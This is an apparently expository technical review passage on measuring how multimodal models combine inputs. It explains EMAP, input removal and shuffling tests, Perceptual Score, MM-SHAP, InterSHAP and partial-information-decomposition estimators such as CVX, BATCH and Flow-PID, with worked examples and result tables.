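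Even a network designed to multiply its inputs may make little use of the multiplication on realistic data. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, trained such a network to predict the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. In a test that masks inputs, interactions between the two made up only 3.7% of the contributions to the network's output.

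Synergy thus depends on the data as well as the function, whereas an interaction concerns all combinations of inputs, including those that never occur. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between the rules that generate data and the statistical patterns that result. Its example has three magnetic spins, which can each point up or down. Each pair tends to point in opposite directions, but all three pairs can't do so at once. The spins influence each other only in pairs, but the total dependence among the three is significantly larger than the sum of the pairwise dependences.

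The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) also notes that different mechanisms can produce overlapping behaviour. It adds that if only some states can occur, a term that seems to involve several variables jointly may be equivalent to a simpler one. For example, when one switch controls both alarms, X1 always equals X2, so X1·X2 = X1.

The amount of synergy is also a poor measure of an interaction's strength. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) found that, in systems with both pairwise and group influences, synergy depended on the balance between the two in a complex, non-linear way.

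### EMAP: removing interactions from a trained model

Hessel and Lee's method for removing interactions from a model's predictions is called EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection. It replaces a trained model's scores with the closest additive ones, so that researchers can check whether the answers get worse. If f(t,v) is the model's score for a text t and an image v, and the test set contains N pairs, the new score for pair i is:

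EMAP(t_i,v_i) = (1/N) Σ_j f(t_i,v_j) + (1/N) Σ_j f(t_j,v_i) − (1/N²) Σ_j Σ_k f(t_j,v_k)

This is the text's average score over all images, plus the image's average score over all texts, minus the grand average. The first two averages both include the model's overall tendency to give high or low scores, so we subtract the grand average to avoid counting that tendency twice.

The procedure has five steps:

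1. Take N labelled pairs of text and image, usually from the test set.
2. Run the model on all N × N combinations of a text with an image, including mismatched ones, and store the scores for each class.
3. For each class, average the stored scores by text, by image and over the whole table.
4. Use the formula to calculate new scores for the N original pairs, and pick the class with the highest score.
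5. Compare the accuracy of these answers with the accuracy of the original model.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the model's scores, measured by the total squared difference over the N × N combinations. The method has no settings to tune and works on any classifier that gives a score for each class.

The next table shows EMAP applied to two networks, one for XOR and one for AND. Each network outputs "yes" if its score is above zero. All four input combinations are equally common.

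| X1 | X2 | XOR score | XOR after EMAP | AND score | AND after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

For XOR, each value of X1 occurs once with a score of 3 and once with a score of −3, so its average is 0. The same is true of X2, and the grand average is also 0. Every new score is therefore 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and the network does no better than chance.

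For AND, the average score is −3 when an input is 0, 0 when it is 1, and −1.5 overall. When both inputs are 1, the new score is 0 + 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5. All the scores stay on the correct side of zero, so accuracy remains 100%, even though the original scores contained an interaction. A drop in accuracy under EMAP shows that interactions were helping the model. If accuracy doesn't drop, an additive version does equally well on those data, but the model may still compute interactions.

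### What Hessel and Lee found in 2020

Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on tasks designed to require interactions. In an artificial task, models received two vectors, each scrambled in its own way, and had to predict whether the dot product of the original vectors was positive. EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They also used two sets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and GQA, whose creators had balanced them to make shortcuts less useful. The model, LXMERT, is a 2019 transformer that first processes text and image separately and then jointly. EMAP reduced its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%. The accuracy after EMAP was about the same as that of models that read only the question, which scored 44.3% and 41.1%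 on the full test sets.

The other seven tasks came from social media and had not been balanced to require interactions. The table compares an additive linear model with the best model capable of interactions, before and after EMAP. The maximum score is 100. AUC measures how well a model ranks examples, and guessing scores 50. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of all positives it finds.

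| Task | Measure | Linear model | Best interactive model | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of an Instagram post | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Relation between the meanings of image and caption on Instagram | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Literal overlap of image and caption on Instagram | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Whether a tweet's image shows the text or adds meaning | Weighted F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
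| Which of two Reddit posts is more popular | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter sentiment, small dataset | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter sentiment, larger dataset | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Only the task about the role of a tweet's image showed a noticeable loss, of 2.4 points. The larger sentiment dataset is the clearest example of how comparing models can mislead. The interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points but kept 4.6 of those points after EMAP, so its advantage must have come mostly from better processing of each input rather than from combining text and image. This is plausible because the model, a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, can also multiply features within the text or within the image.

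For the six tasks without a noticeable loss, the original model and its additive version also gave the same answer in more than 95% of cases, so their similar accuracies did not come from many changed answers cancelling out. In the task about the tweet's image, they agreed in 85.5% of cases. Retraining the same model from a different random start changed more answers, with 75.5% agreement, but reduced the F1 score by only 0.2 points. Compared with retraining, EMAP more often changed answers that the original model had got right.

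Hessel and Lee caution that EMAP describes a particular model on particular data, not the reasoning a task requires. Their experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, and a stronger model might find useful interactions where those found none.

### Later comparisons

Researchers can also build an additive model from the start. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, trained separate networks on each modality and averaged their scores. On CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express emotions, one audio network and one video network reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for two video networks and 58.2% for two audio networks. The second modality therefore helped a lot, even though the model included no interaction between modalities.

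When Burenko and Vetrov trained the audio and video parts jointly in a network of the same size, accuracy fell to 56.7%. The best of six methods designed to improve joint training raised this to 65.0%. The joint network passed both sets of features through a single linear layer, so its scores are additive too, and the difference between it and the separate networks comes from training rather than interaction. They tested interaction better by comparing with networks that let audio and video features affect each other at intermediate layers. These networks reached at most 58.9%.

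The same joint design slightly outperformed separate networks on Hateful Memes, a dataset built to require both image and text. It reached 72.4%, compared with 71.3% for a text-only network. But the text part of the joint network reached 72.2% on its own, and Burenko and Vetrov suggest that training with images may have helped that part learn from the text. The joint network also couldn't have used an interaction between image and text, because its final layer was linear.

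*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) compares EMAP with other measures on artificial data. EMAP lowered a network's F1 score by 43.5 points on XOR data and didn't change it when one modality contained all the information. It changed the score by only 0.6 points for a network trained on data with no meaningful information about the label. Yet interactions accounted for 58% of that network's behaviour according to a measure based on masking inputs, and its predictions had more synergy under PID than those of the XOR network. The network seems to have learned interactions that were useless for the task, and removing them couldn't lower a score that was already no better than chance.

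Averages can also hide interactions that matter for rare cases. Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks to identify four types of blood cell from RNA and proteins, and EMAP had no effect on their overall performance. According to the masking measure, the predictions depended largely on interactions for two rare types, which made up only about 6% of the cells. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the model's scores before and after EMAP for each example or class, as well as overall.

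EMAP also treats the model as a whole, so it doesn't show which component causes an interaction. *Separating Module Gain From Transport Plan Contribution* (2026), on recognising emotions from faces and voices, instead varies how one module routes information between sound and video while keeping the rest of the module the same.

### Mismatched pairs, cost and the choice of scale

EMAP runs the model on every text with every image, and most of these pairs make no sense, such as the question "What colour is the banana?" with a photograph of a car park. Training usually does little to teach a model sensible scores for such pairs, but they affect the averages as much as any others. If a model scores them erratically, EMAP may lower its accuracy even if it uses no interaction between text and image on ordinary pairs.

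However, mismatched pairs can reveal interactions that don't show up in ordinary data. When one switch controls both alarms, no ordinary clip distinguishes a network that multiplies its inputs from one that looks only at the light. Combining the picture from one clip with the soundtrack from another shows the difference. Accuracy after EMAP would still be perfect here, so a researcher would have to look at the scores for the recombined clips.

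The number of runs grows with the square of the test set's size. A test set of 500 pairs requires 250,000 runs, and one of 10,000 pairs requires 100 million. For large test sets, Hessel and Lee recommend applying EMAP repeatedly to random samples of about 500 pairs.

Whether a function is additive also depends on the scale of its output. Swift and colleagues worked with models that predict the logarithm of a patient's risk. Suppose each of two warning signs adds 1 to this number, so that the log-risk is 0 with neither sign, 1 with either sign alone and 2 with both. The signs are additive on this scale. Converting these values to risks gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second sign adds more risk if the first is present. Swift and colleagues therefore measured interactions on the log scale, to avoid mistaking an effect of the conversion for something the model had learned. Converting a classifier's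 scores to probabilities can also create an interaction. Hessel and Lee apply EMAP to the scores before this conversion.

A change of scale can also remove some interactions, but not the kind in XOR. The outputs of AND, 0 and 1, are not a sum of separate contributions from each input, but an additive score with a threshold reproduces them. For XOR, the proof uses only which scores are above the threshold. It still holds after any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order, so a network that solves XOR has an interaction on every such scale.

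## What does removing or shuffling an input show?

EMAP runs a model on every combination of text and image. Most other tests are simpler. They remove one input, or swap it for another example's, and check how much worse the model does. A large drop in performance shows that the model needs that input, but not that it combines the two inputs.

### What a drop measures

Suppose we remove a photograph, X1, and keep its caption, X2. The information lost about the answer is

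I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X2;Y) = I(X1;Y|X2) = U1 + S

The test gives only this sum, not its two parts. Two of the earlier tasks show why this matters: naming the animal and its age, and saying whether the photograph and caption disagree (XOR). In both, removing the photograph removes 1 bit of information about the correct answer. Accuracy also falls from 100% to 50% in both, because someone with only the caption must guess the animal in the first task and the answer in the second. Yet only XOR requires an interaction, since two separate classifiers could do the first task.

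We could also test the photograph alone. It gives 1 bit about animal and age but 0 bits about the disagreement, so this second test distinguishes the two tasks. In general, though, it measures I(X1;Y) = R + U1. Subtracting the first result from the second gives R − S, the interaction information, in which redundancy and synergy can cancel out.

These equations describe an ideal predictor. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives the link between a model's loss and mutual information by assuming that the model gives the correct probabilities and that the test fills in the missing input with values that are plausible given the remaining one. Real tests rarely meet either assumption. Accuracy is also a cruder measure than information, since it changes only when the model's top answer does.

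Even so, Liang and colleagues found roughly the pattern that U1 + S predicts. They measured how much accuracy models lost when a modality was missing, then compared that loss with a decomposition of the same models' predictions. The loss had a correlation of 0.8 with the missing modality's unique information. Some models lost a lot of accuracy even though the missing modality had little unique information. Among cases where this unique information was at most 0.05, the loss had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and only 0.01 with redundancy.

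### What to put in place of the missing input

A trained network is usually built to take all its inputs, so researchers who remove one have to replace it with zeros (a black image, for example), random noise, an average over the dataset, or the input from another example. They can instead train a new network without that modality, but this measures what the task requires rather than what the original network uses.

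Replacing an input with zeros or noise removes all its information about the example, but the training data may not have included anything like them. The network's output can then change because the input is strange rather than because useful information is missing. Swift and colleagues used three replacements to measure how much of a brain tumour model's output came from interactions. The share was 3.0% with average values and 3.5% with inputs from other patients, but 12.1% with zeros. They suggest checking high interaction scores in other studies for the same problem.

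The choice between removing and shuffling an input also matters for question answering. LXMERT, the transformer that Hessel and Lee tested with EMAP, answers about 70% of questions correctly on VQA 2.0. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) reports that its accuracy is 31% without the image and 8% without the question. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) instead swaps inputs between examples, and reports 36.5% with the wrong image and 27.4% with the wrong question. Accuracy is higher with the wrong question than with no question, probably because the wrong question still prompts common answers such as "yes", which are often right by luck.

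### Shuffling and the Perceptual Score

Gat and colleagues turned shuffling into a standard measure. To calculate the Perceptual Score of a modality:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the test set.
2. Replace the modality in each example with that of a randomly chosen example, and measure accuracy again. Gat and colleagues average over five replacements.
3. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.
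4. Divide by the model's original accuracy, to compare models on one task, or by the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, to compare tasks.

For LXMERT, shuffling images cost 32.5 points and shuffling questions 41.6 points, or 47% and 60% of its original accuracy.

The score is good at exposing shortcuts. CSS was the most accurate model that Gat and colleagues tested on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset in which common answers differ between training and test. On yes-or-no questions, shuffling the images reduced its accuracy only from 83.1% to 82.5%. CSS trains on extra artificial examples, which also even out the proportions of "yes" and "no". When Gat and colleagues gave another model the same balance of answers without altering any images or questions, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to the 57.9% of CSS.

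*SHAPE* (2022) objects that the Perceptual Score averages over replacements from the same class and replacements from other classes, whose effects can cancel out. Suppose one network identifies the animal in a photograph and another detects whether a photograph and its caption disagree. Shuffling the photographs reduces both to 50% accuracy. But if we swap photographs only between examples with the same answer, the first network is always right, because a dog replaces a dog, while the second is still right only half the time.

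These restricted swaps preserve the relation between each input and the answer, like the re-pairing in the Bertschinger definition, so they are a better test of synergy. They still don't detect interactions reliably. For example, the earlier network that adds up a warning light and a siren falls to 75% accuracy, because when the count is 1, a soundtrack from another clip with a count of 1 gives the wrong total half the time.

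### Shapley shares and MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank argue against using accuracy at all. If a model's answer is already wrong, removing an input can't lower its accuracy, even if the model relied on that input. Accuracy can also mislead when the task is to judge whether an image matches a caption. A model that correctly rejects a photograph of a dog paired with a caption about a cat will usually also reject a random photograph paired with that caption. Its accuracy doesn't change when the photograph is swapped, so the model seems not to use the photograph.

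Their method, MM-SHAP, measures changes in the model's output instead, using Shapley values from game theory. We add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, record how much each one changes the output when it is added, and average the changes. If v(1) is the output with only input 1 present, and v(∅) the output with neither, the Shapley value of input 1 is

φ1 = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

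MM-SHAP treats every word and every patch of the image as a separate input:

1. Divide the image into about as many patches as the text has words or word pieces.
2. Hide random sets of words and patches, using a placeholder for words and black for patches, and record the output each time.
3. Estimate the Shapley value of every word and patch.
4. Add up the absolute values for the text and for the image, and calculate each modality's share of the total.

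Parcalabescu and Frank applied this to six models on a benchmark of captions with small errors. For correct captions, the text's share was 50.7% for CLIP, which encodes text and image separately before comparing them, 41.9% for LXMERT, and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. The models leaned in different directions, whereas earlier studies had found that all models preferred the same modality. On VQA 2.0, LXMERT was almost balanced, at 51.5% text, although its Perceptual Score was clearly higher for text. The two results needn't conflict, because the Perceptual Score measures lost accuracy, while the text's share measures the size of changes in the output.

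Later work extends the method to models that generate text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) averages the shares over all the words a model produces, and *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) does a similar analysis of speech recognition from sound and lip movements. These shares help show whether a model ignores a modality. But a 50:50 split doesn't show that the model combines the two, since a network that adds two equally important scores, one from each modality, has the same split.

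### Interaction terms and InterSHAP

Wenderoth and colleagues designed InterSHAP to measure the interaction itself. With two inputs, it calculates

interaction = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

The interaction is zero if the output is additive. InterSHAP divides the absolute value of the interaction by the sum of three absolute values: the interaction, the effect of input 1 alone, v(1) − v(∅), and the effect of input 2 alone, v(2) − v(∅).

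The table shows the results of these tests on four small networks, with one example each. The sum network outputs a count, and the others output the probability of the correct answer. For the first three networks, a missing input is replaced by an average over its two equally likely values. The fourth network can name the animal from either the photograph or the caption, and guesses if both are missing.

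| Network and example | v(∅) | v(1) = v(2) | v(1,2) | Drop without one input | Shapley value of each input | Interaction | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: light and siren are both on | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| AND: the lips move and there is speech | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 33% |
| XOR: photograph and caption disagree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% |
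| Either: photograph and caption both show a dog | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 33% |

Removing one input lowers the output by 0.5 for the sum, for AND and for XOR. The Shapley shares are 50:50 in every row. Only the interaction term distinguishes the sum from XOR.

In Wenderoth and colleagues' experiments, InterSHAP was 99.7% for the XOR function and 98.0% for a neural network trained on XOR data. When one modality contained all the information, it was 0% for the function and 0.2% for the network. For a network that merged its inputs only just before the output layer, InterSHAP was 0.5% on the XOR data and the F1 score was no better than chance, as expected of a network that can't compute XOR.

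Values on medical data were much lower, ranging from 0.4% to 1.9% for identifying blood cells and from 1.2% to 12.3% for two tasks with intensive care records. Swift and colleagues found values between 3.0% and 4.8% for four models of brain tumour survival. The model with the worst predictions had the highest value, so more interaction doesn't explain why the other models did better.

InterSHAP, like other tests for additivity, depends on the scale of the output. The AND network gets 33%, although applying a threshold to an additive score is enough to compute AND. Wenderoth and colleagues also created data in which the label depends on whether a sum of features from both modalities exceeds a threshold. A network trained on these data got 15.1%, even though the rule needs no interaction in the score, probably because they applied InterSHAP to probabilities instead of scores. Swift and colleagues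 confirmed that a weighted sum of two separate risk scores gets zero on the log-risk scale.

This problem also affects recent results. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, report InterSHAP values between 4.7% and 18.2% for networks that combine two modalities through a single linear layer. Such a network's scores are additive across the two modalities, so the interaction presumably comes from converting those scores to probabilities.

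*MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates a similar interaction term for each pairing of an image patch with a word, to show which parts of the inputs affect each other. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* uses related terms for models that compare images with text, on the grounds that most visual explanations show only the importance of individual parts.

### When removing an input costs nothing

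In the last row of the table, removing either input has no effect because the network can use the other. Testing one modality at a time would suggest that the network uses neither, but removing both reduces it to guessing. Gat and colleagues found a similarly ambiguous case in a task where models answer a series of questions about an image. Shuffling the image's caption didn't change one model's score at all, which they took as a sign that the caption was redundant. The result could equally mean that the model ignored useful information in the caption.

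Redundancy can also be partial. Gat and colleagues tested a model that counts people in a crowd from an image and a sound recording, and found that shuffling the sound hurt the model's performance more when the image was poor.

The choice of replacement determines whether a test reveals reliance on redundant information. Suppose every caption names the animal in its photograph, and a network reads only the photograph. If we replace the photograph with a random one, accuracy drops to 50%, which shows that the network relies on it. If we instead choose a replacement that fits the caption, a dog replaces a dog and accuracy stays at 100%. This second test avoids unrealistic pairs and measures I(X1;Y|X2), which is zero here, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the photograph. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) notes that ignoring redundancy makes sense when choosing which inputs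 to keep, but not when explaining how inputs relate to the answer.

Shapley values instead divide redundant information between the inputs, as *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so each input in the last row has a value of 0.25. InterSHAP, however, counts the overlap as an interaction of −0.5 and then drops the minus sign. This may partly explain why Wenderoth and colleagues measured 38.6% for a network trained on data with the same information in both modalities. Reporting the sign helps because a positive interaction means that the inputs do more together than separately, while a negative one means that they overlap or conflict.

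### Attempts to split the drop

Several newer methods try to separate the parts that removal mixes together. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) splits the benefit of adding an input into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes the same split by measuring the benefit of adding the input to every possible set of other inputs. The smallest benefit counts as unique. Redundancy is the benefit of the input on its own minus the smallest benefit, and synergy is the largest benefit minus the benefit of the input on its own.

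With two modalities, however, the formula can compare only two benefits of a modality, one without the other modality and one with it. The benefit without it is always either the smallest or the largest, so redundancy or synergy must be zero. In the earlier example, where picture and sound each reveal who is speaking and together reveal whether face and voice match, both benefits are 1 bit. The formula then gives 1 bit of unique information and misses the bit of redundancy and the bit of synergy.

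*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) estimates a PID instead of removing inputs. It defines a modality's contribution as its share of all unique information, U1/(U1 + U2), so that synergy doesn't inflate the contribution of a single modality. But the measure is undefined for XOR, a task that requires combining the inputs, because U1 and U2 are both zero.

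Chen and colleagues take the examples that two single-modality predictors both get wrong and count how often the full model gets them right. They call this conditional recovery and treat it as a sign of synergy. However, an additive model can also recover such examples. Suppose the correct label is disgust. The face predictor assigns 0.5 to anger, 0.4 to disgust and 0.1 to fear, while the voice predictor assigns 0.5 to fear, 0.4 to disgust and 0.1 to anger. Both are wrong, but their average is right, with 0.4 for disgust and 0.3 for each of the others. On the CREMA-D emotion clips, Chen and colleagues' networks with a single linear fusion layer recovered 10.1% of the examples that both predictors missed when trained with an existing method, and 18.4% when trained with their own.

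## How are these quantities estimated for images, sound and text?

In the examples so far, each source had only a few possible values, so we could list every probability. Photographs, recordings and sentences have far too many possible values to list, so researchers have to estimate the split. Except where noted, the estimators below use the Bertschinger definition, which is based on the pairing of the sources with the least joint information.

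### Why counting fails

Counting how often each combination of photograph, caption and answer occurs in a dataset is the simplest way to estimate their probabilities, but it fails because most photographs occur only once. If every photograph and every caption is unique, each one determines the answer in the table of counts, so I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y) both equal H(Y). The equations then have only one solution, in which all of H(Y) is redundant. Counting would give this result for any task, including XOR and even labels assigned at random.

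The search for the pairing with the least joint information also becomes too large, because it has one unknown for every combination of the two inputs' values and an answer. Two inputs with 100 possible values each and four possible answers give 40,000 unknowns, which a computer can handle. But a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30.

### CVX: grouping the inputs

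Liang and colleagues proposed two estimators for multimodal data. The simpler one, CVX, reduces each input to one of a small number of groups:

1. Convert each input into a list of features, for example with a pretrained network.
2. Sort the features of each modality into clusters. Liang and colleagues used 20 per modality for real datasets.
3. Replace each input with the number of its cluster, and count how often each combination of two clusters and an answer occurs.
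4. Among all tables with the same pair distributions, find the one that leaves the most uncertainty about the answer, H_q(Y|X1,X2).
5. Use this table to calculate R, U1, U2 and S.

Since H(Y) is fixed, the table with the most remaining uncertainty also has the least joint information. Standard software can solve this problem exactly for up to about 100 values per variable.

The result is exact for the clusters, but the clusters may lose information about the original inputs. Suppose a photograph and its caption both identify an animal, so their redundancy is 1 bit. If 10% of photographs and, independently, 10% of captions end up in the wrong cluster, each cluster number gives 0.531 bits about the animal. Together they give 0.742 bits, because two clusters that agree are more reliable than one. The split is now R = 0.531 and S = 0.211 bits, so poor clustering has turned some of the redundancy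 into synergy.

Small datasets can also inflate the synergy estimate. Random variation makes inputs look slightly more informative than they are, and this error grows with the number of cells in the table. For a yes-or-no answer, K clusters and N examples, the error is roughly (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With 5,000 examples and 20 clusters per source, that is 0.003 bits for each source but 0.058 bits for the 400 combinations of clusters. Nearly all of the 0.058 bits is added to the synergy estimate. Using more clusters loses less information but increases this error.

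### BATCH: learning the pairing

The second estimator, BATCH, uses neural networks to learn the pairing, so it needs no clusters:

1. Train three classifiers to predict the answer, one from each source and one from both. Leave them unchanged from then on.
2. Draw a batch of examples (256 in Liang and colleagues' experiments) and consider every pairing of an X1 with an X2 from the batch.
3. Use two small networks, called encoders, to convert each input, together with a possible answer, into a vector. The exponential of the two vectors' dot product is the score for that pairing and answer.
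4. Rescale the scores with Sinkhorn's algorithm until they agree with the single-source classifiers.
5. Calculate the joint information under the rescaled scores, and adjust the encoders to reduce it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new batches until training converges.

To see how the rescaling works, suppose a batch has two photographs and two questions. The photograph classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for photograph 1 and 0.4 for photograph 2. The question classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for question 1 and 0.5 for question 2. Each photograph makes up half of the batch, as does each question, so the rows of the table for "yes" must add up to 0.4 and 0.2, and the columns to 0.35 and 0.25.

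Sinkhorn's algorithm multiplies each row by whatever number gives it the right total, then does the same for each column, and repeats this until both fit. If all scores start out equal, the result is:

| Probability of "yes" | Question 1 | Question 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.4 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Other starting scores lead to other tables with the same totals, so the encoders can still vary the pairing. Once training has finished, the joint information under the learned pairing, I_q, gives the four parts:

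- R = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I_q
- U1 = I_q − I(X2;Y)
- U2 = I_q − I(X1;Y)
- S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I_q

The three mutual informations on the right come from the three classifiers. (The appendix to Liang and colleagues' paper gives R as I_q itself. This must be a mistake, because I_q also includes both unique parts.)

If the encoders don't find the best pairing, I_q is too high, which makes both unique parts too large and R and S too small. If the classifier that uses both sources is too weak, it lowers only S, as Liang and colleagues point out. A weak single-source classifier can be more misleading, because it can make unique information appear as synergy. For example, if the photograph classifier can't recognise animals but the classifier that uses both sources can, the animal counts as information that requires both sources.

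### How accurate are CVX and BATCH?

For the AND, OR and XOR of two fair bits, both estimators, CVX and BATCH, recover the exact values. In a harder test, Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, added noise to the bits, which made the sources continuous. Both still estimated at least 0.99 bits of synergy for XOR. For a task with 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.5 bits unique to one source, CVX estimated 0.50 and 0.49 bits, and BATCH estimated 0.55 and 0.37.

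Estimation is much harder for high-dimensional data. Liang and colleagues generated three sets of 50 random features. One set went into both sources, and each of the other two went into only one. A fixed transformation turned these into two 100-dimensional inputs, and the label depended on selected features. The table shows the results in bits and omits each estimator's zero estimates. It includes Flow-PID, a later estimator described below, which its developers ran on data generated in the same way.

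| Features that determine the label | Stated truth | CVX | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both sources | R 0.58 | R 0.16, S 0.05 | R 0.29, U1 0.02, U2 0.02 | R 0.51 |
| Only in X1 | U1 0.56 | U1 0.16, S 0.05 | U1 0.30 | U1 0.49 |
| Only in X2 | U2 0.54 | U2 0.17, S 0.05 | U2 0.30 | U2 0.51 |
| Some from X1 and some from X2 | S 0.56 | R 0.07, U2 0.01, S 0.14 | R 0.11, U1 0.02, U2 0.02, S 0.15 | R 0.12, S 0.30 |

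The largest part is right in every case, but CVX and BATCH recover only about a quarter of the stated synergy in the last row. They also assign 0.07 and 0.11 bits to redundancy, which should be zero.

However, the stated true values are themselves doubtful. Liang and colleagues didn't know how much information the inputs contained about Y, so they estimated it from their best model's accuracy, using the upper bound I(X1,X2;Y) ≤ H(Y) + log2(accuracy). They then assigned the whole amount to the part they had designed the data to contain. The 0.56 bits in the last row corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%.

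If 74% is the best possible accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label, the inputs contain between 0.17 and 0.48 bits of information about the label. The lower figure applies if every prediction is equally uncertain, and the higher one if 48% of examples can be predicted with certainty and the rest only by chance. The totals in the last row are 0.22 bits for CVX, 0.30 for BATCH and 0.42 for Flow-PID, so all three are within the possible range.

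The redundancy may also be partly real. The label depends on whether an average of transformed features is above a threshold, and such a label can have redundancy even if the sources are independent, as AND does. In the simplest case, the label is 1 if the sum of two independent standard normal numbers is positive and 0 otherwise. Each number alone gives 0.28 bits about the label, and both together give 1 bit. By symmetry, neither has unique information, so R = 0.28 and S = 0.72 bits. Noise in the label brings R and S closer together. The last row is therefore not a reliable measure of how far each estimator is from the Bertschinger values.

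Liang and colleagues recommend using the estimates mainly to judge which part is largest in a dataset. To test the estimates in practice, they found the artificial dataset whose split was most similar to that of a new dataset, and picked the three models that did best on the artificial one. These models reached 95% to 100% of the best model's performance on the new dataset. But this is a fairly easy test, since it allows three choices out of ten models.

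### Gaussian estimators

If the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian, formulas based on their covariances replace the classifiers and the large table. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, search only among Gaussian pairings and correct the result for small samples. They say their estimates are technically a bound, because a non-Gaussian pairing might have less joint information.

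Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, proved that if both pair distributions are Gaussian, the search can be limited to Gaussian pairings. For any pairing, there is a Gaussian one with the same variances and covariances. It has the same pair distributions as the data, since those are Gaussian, and it leaves at least as much uncertainty about the target, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance.

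Their algorithm, Thin-PID, writes the sources as

X1 = H1·Y + n1 and X2 = H2·Y + n2

where the matrices H1 and H2 describe how each source depends on the target, and n1 and n2 are noise. The pair distributions determine everything except the correlation between n1 and n2, so the algorithm only has to vary this correlation. When both sources had more than 100 dimensions, it was over ten times as fast as Venkatesh and colleagues' method. In tests with known answers, its errors were below 10^−12, compared with more than 10^−8 for the older method. These are errors of calculation for known covariances, and errors from estimating the covariances on real data are far larger.

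These methods also work for targets made up of several numbers, where the "smaller of the two" rule can fail. For example, let the target be two independent standard normal numbers. X1 contains the first number multiplied by three and the second unscaled, each with added noise of variance 1. X2 is the same with the weights swapped. Each source gives 2.16 bits about the target, so the rule would count all of it as redundant. The Bertschinger definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1.16 bits unique to each source and 0.14 bits of synergy.

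Small samples can produce synergy here too. Suppose each source has 50 features, none of them related to the target, and we fit a Gaussian model to 200 examples. By chance, the features of one source will explain about a quarter of the target's variance, and all 100 features about half. This corresponds to 0.21 bits for each source and 0.50 bits for both, so we would estimate 0.21 bits of redundancy and 0.29 bits of synergy from noise alone. A bias correction therefore matters, but Venkatesh and colleagues call theirs heuristic and say its accuracy in new settings is unknown.

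A more basic problem with Gaussian methods is that they describe how variables are related only through covariances, so they miss interactions such as XOR, where neither source is correlated with the answer. A Gaussian formula gives 0 bits of total information for XOR, although the true total is 1 bit. It does detect synergy when the answer is a sum of the sources, but that kind of synergy doesn't prove an interaction.

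### Normalising flows

Real images and sounds are rarely Gaussian, so Zhao and colleagues first transform them with normalising flows, which are neural networks that we can run backwards because each output comes from exactly one input. Their estimator, Flow-PID, trains one flow for each source and one for the target, so that each source and the target become approximately jointly Gaussian. It then applies Thin-PID to the transformed variables. Zhao and colleagues prove that transforming each variable separately in this way leaves all four parts unchanged.

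Flow-PID was tested on Gaussian data distorted by taking cubes and cube roots, for which the true split of information is known. The table compares Flow-PID with Venkatesh and colleagues' method applied directly to the distorted data.

| Dimensions of each source | Method | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Truth | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Flow-PID | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
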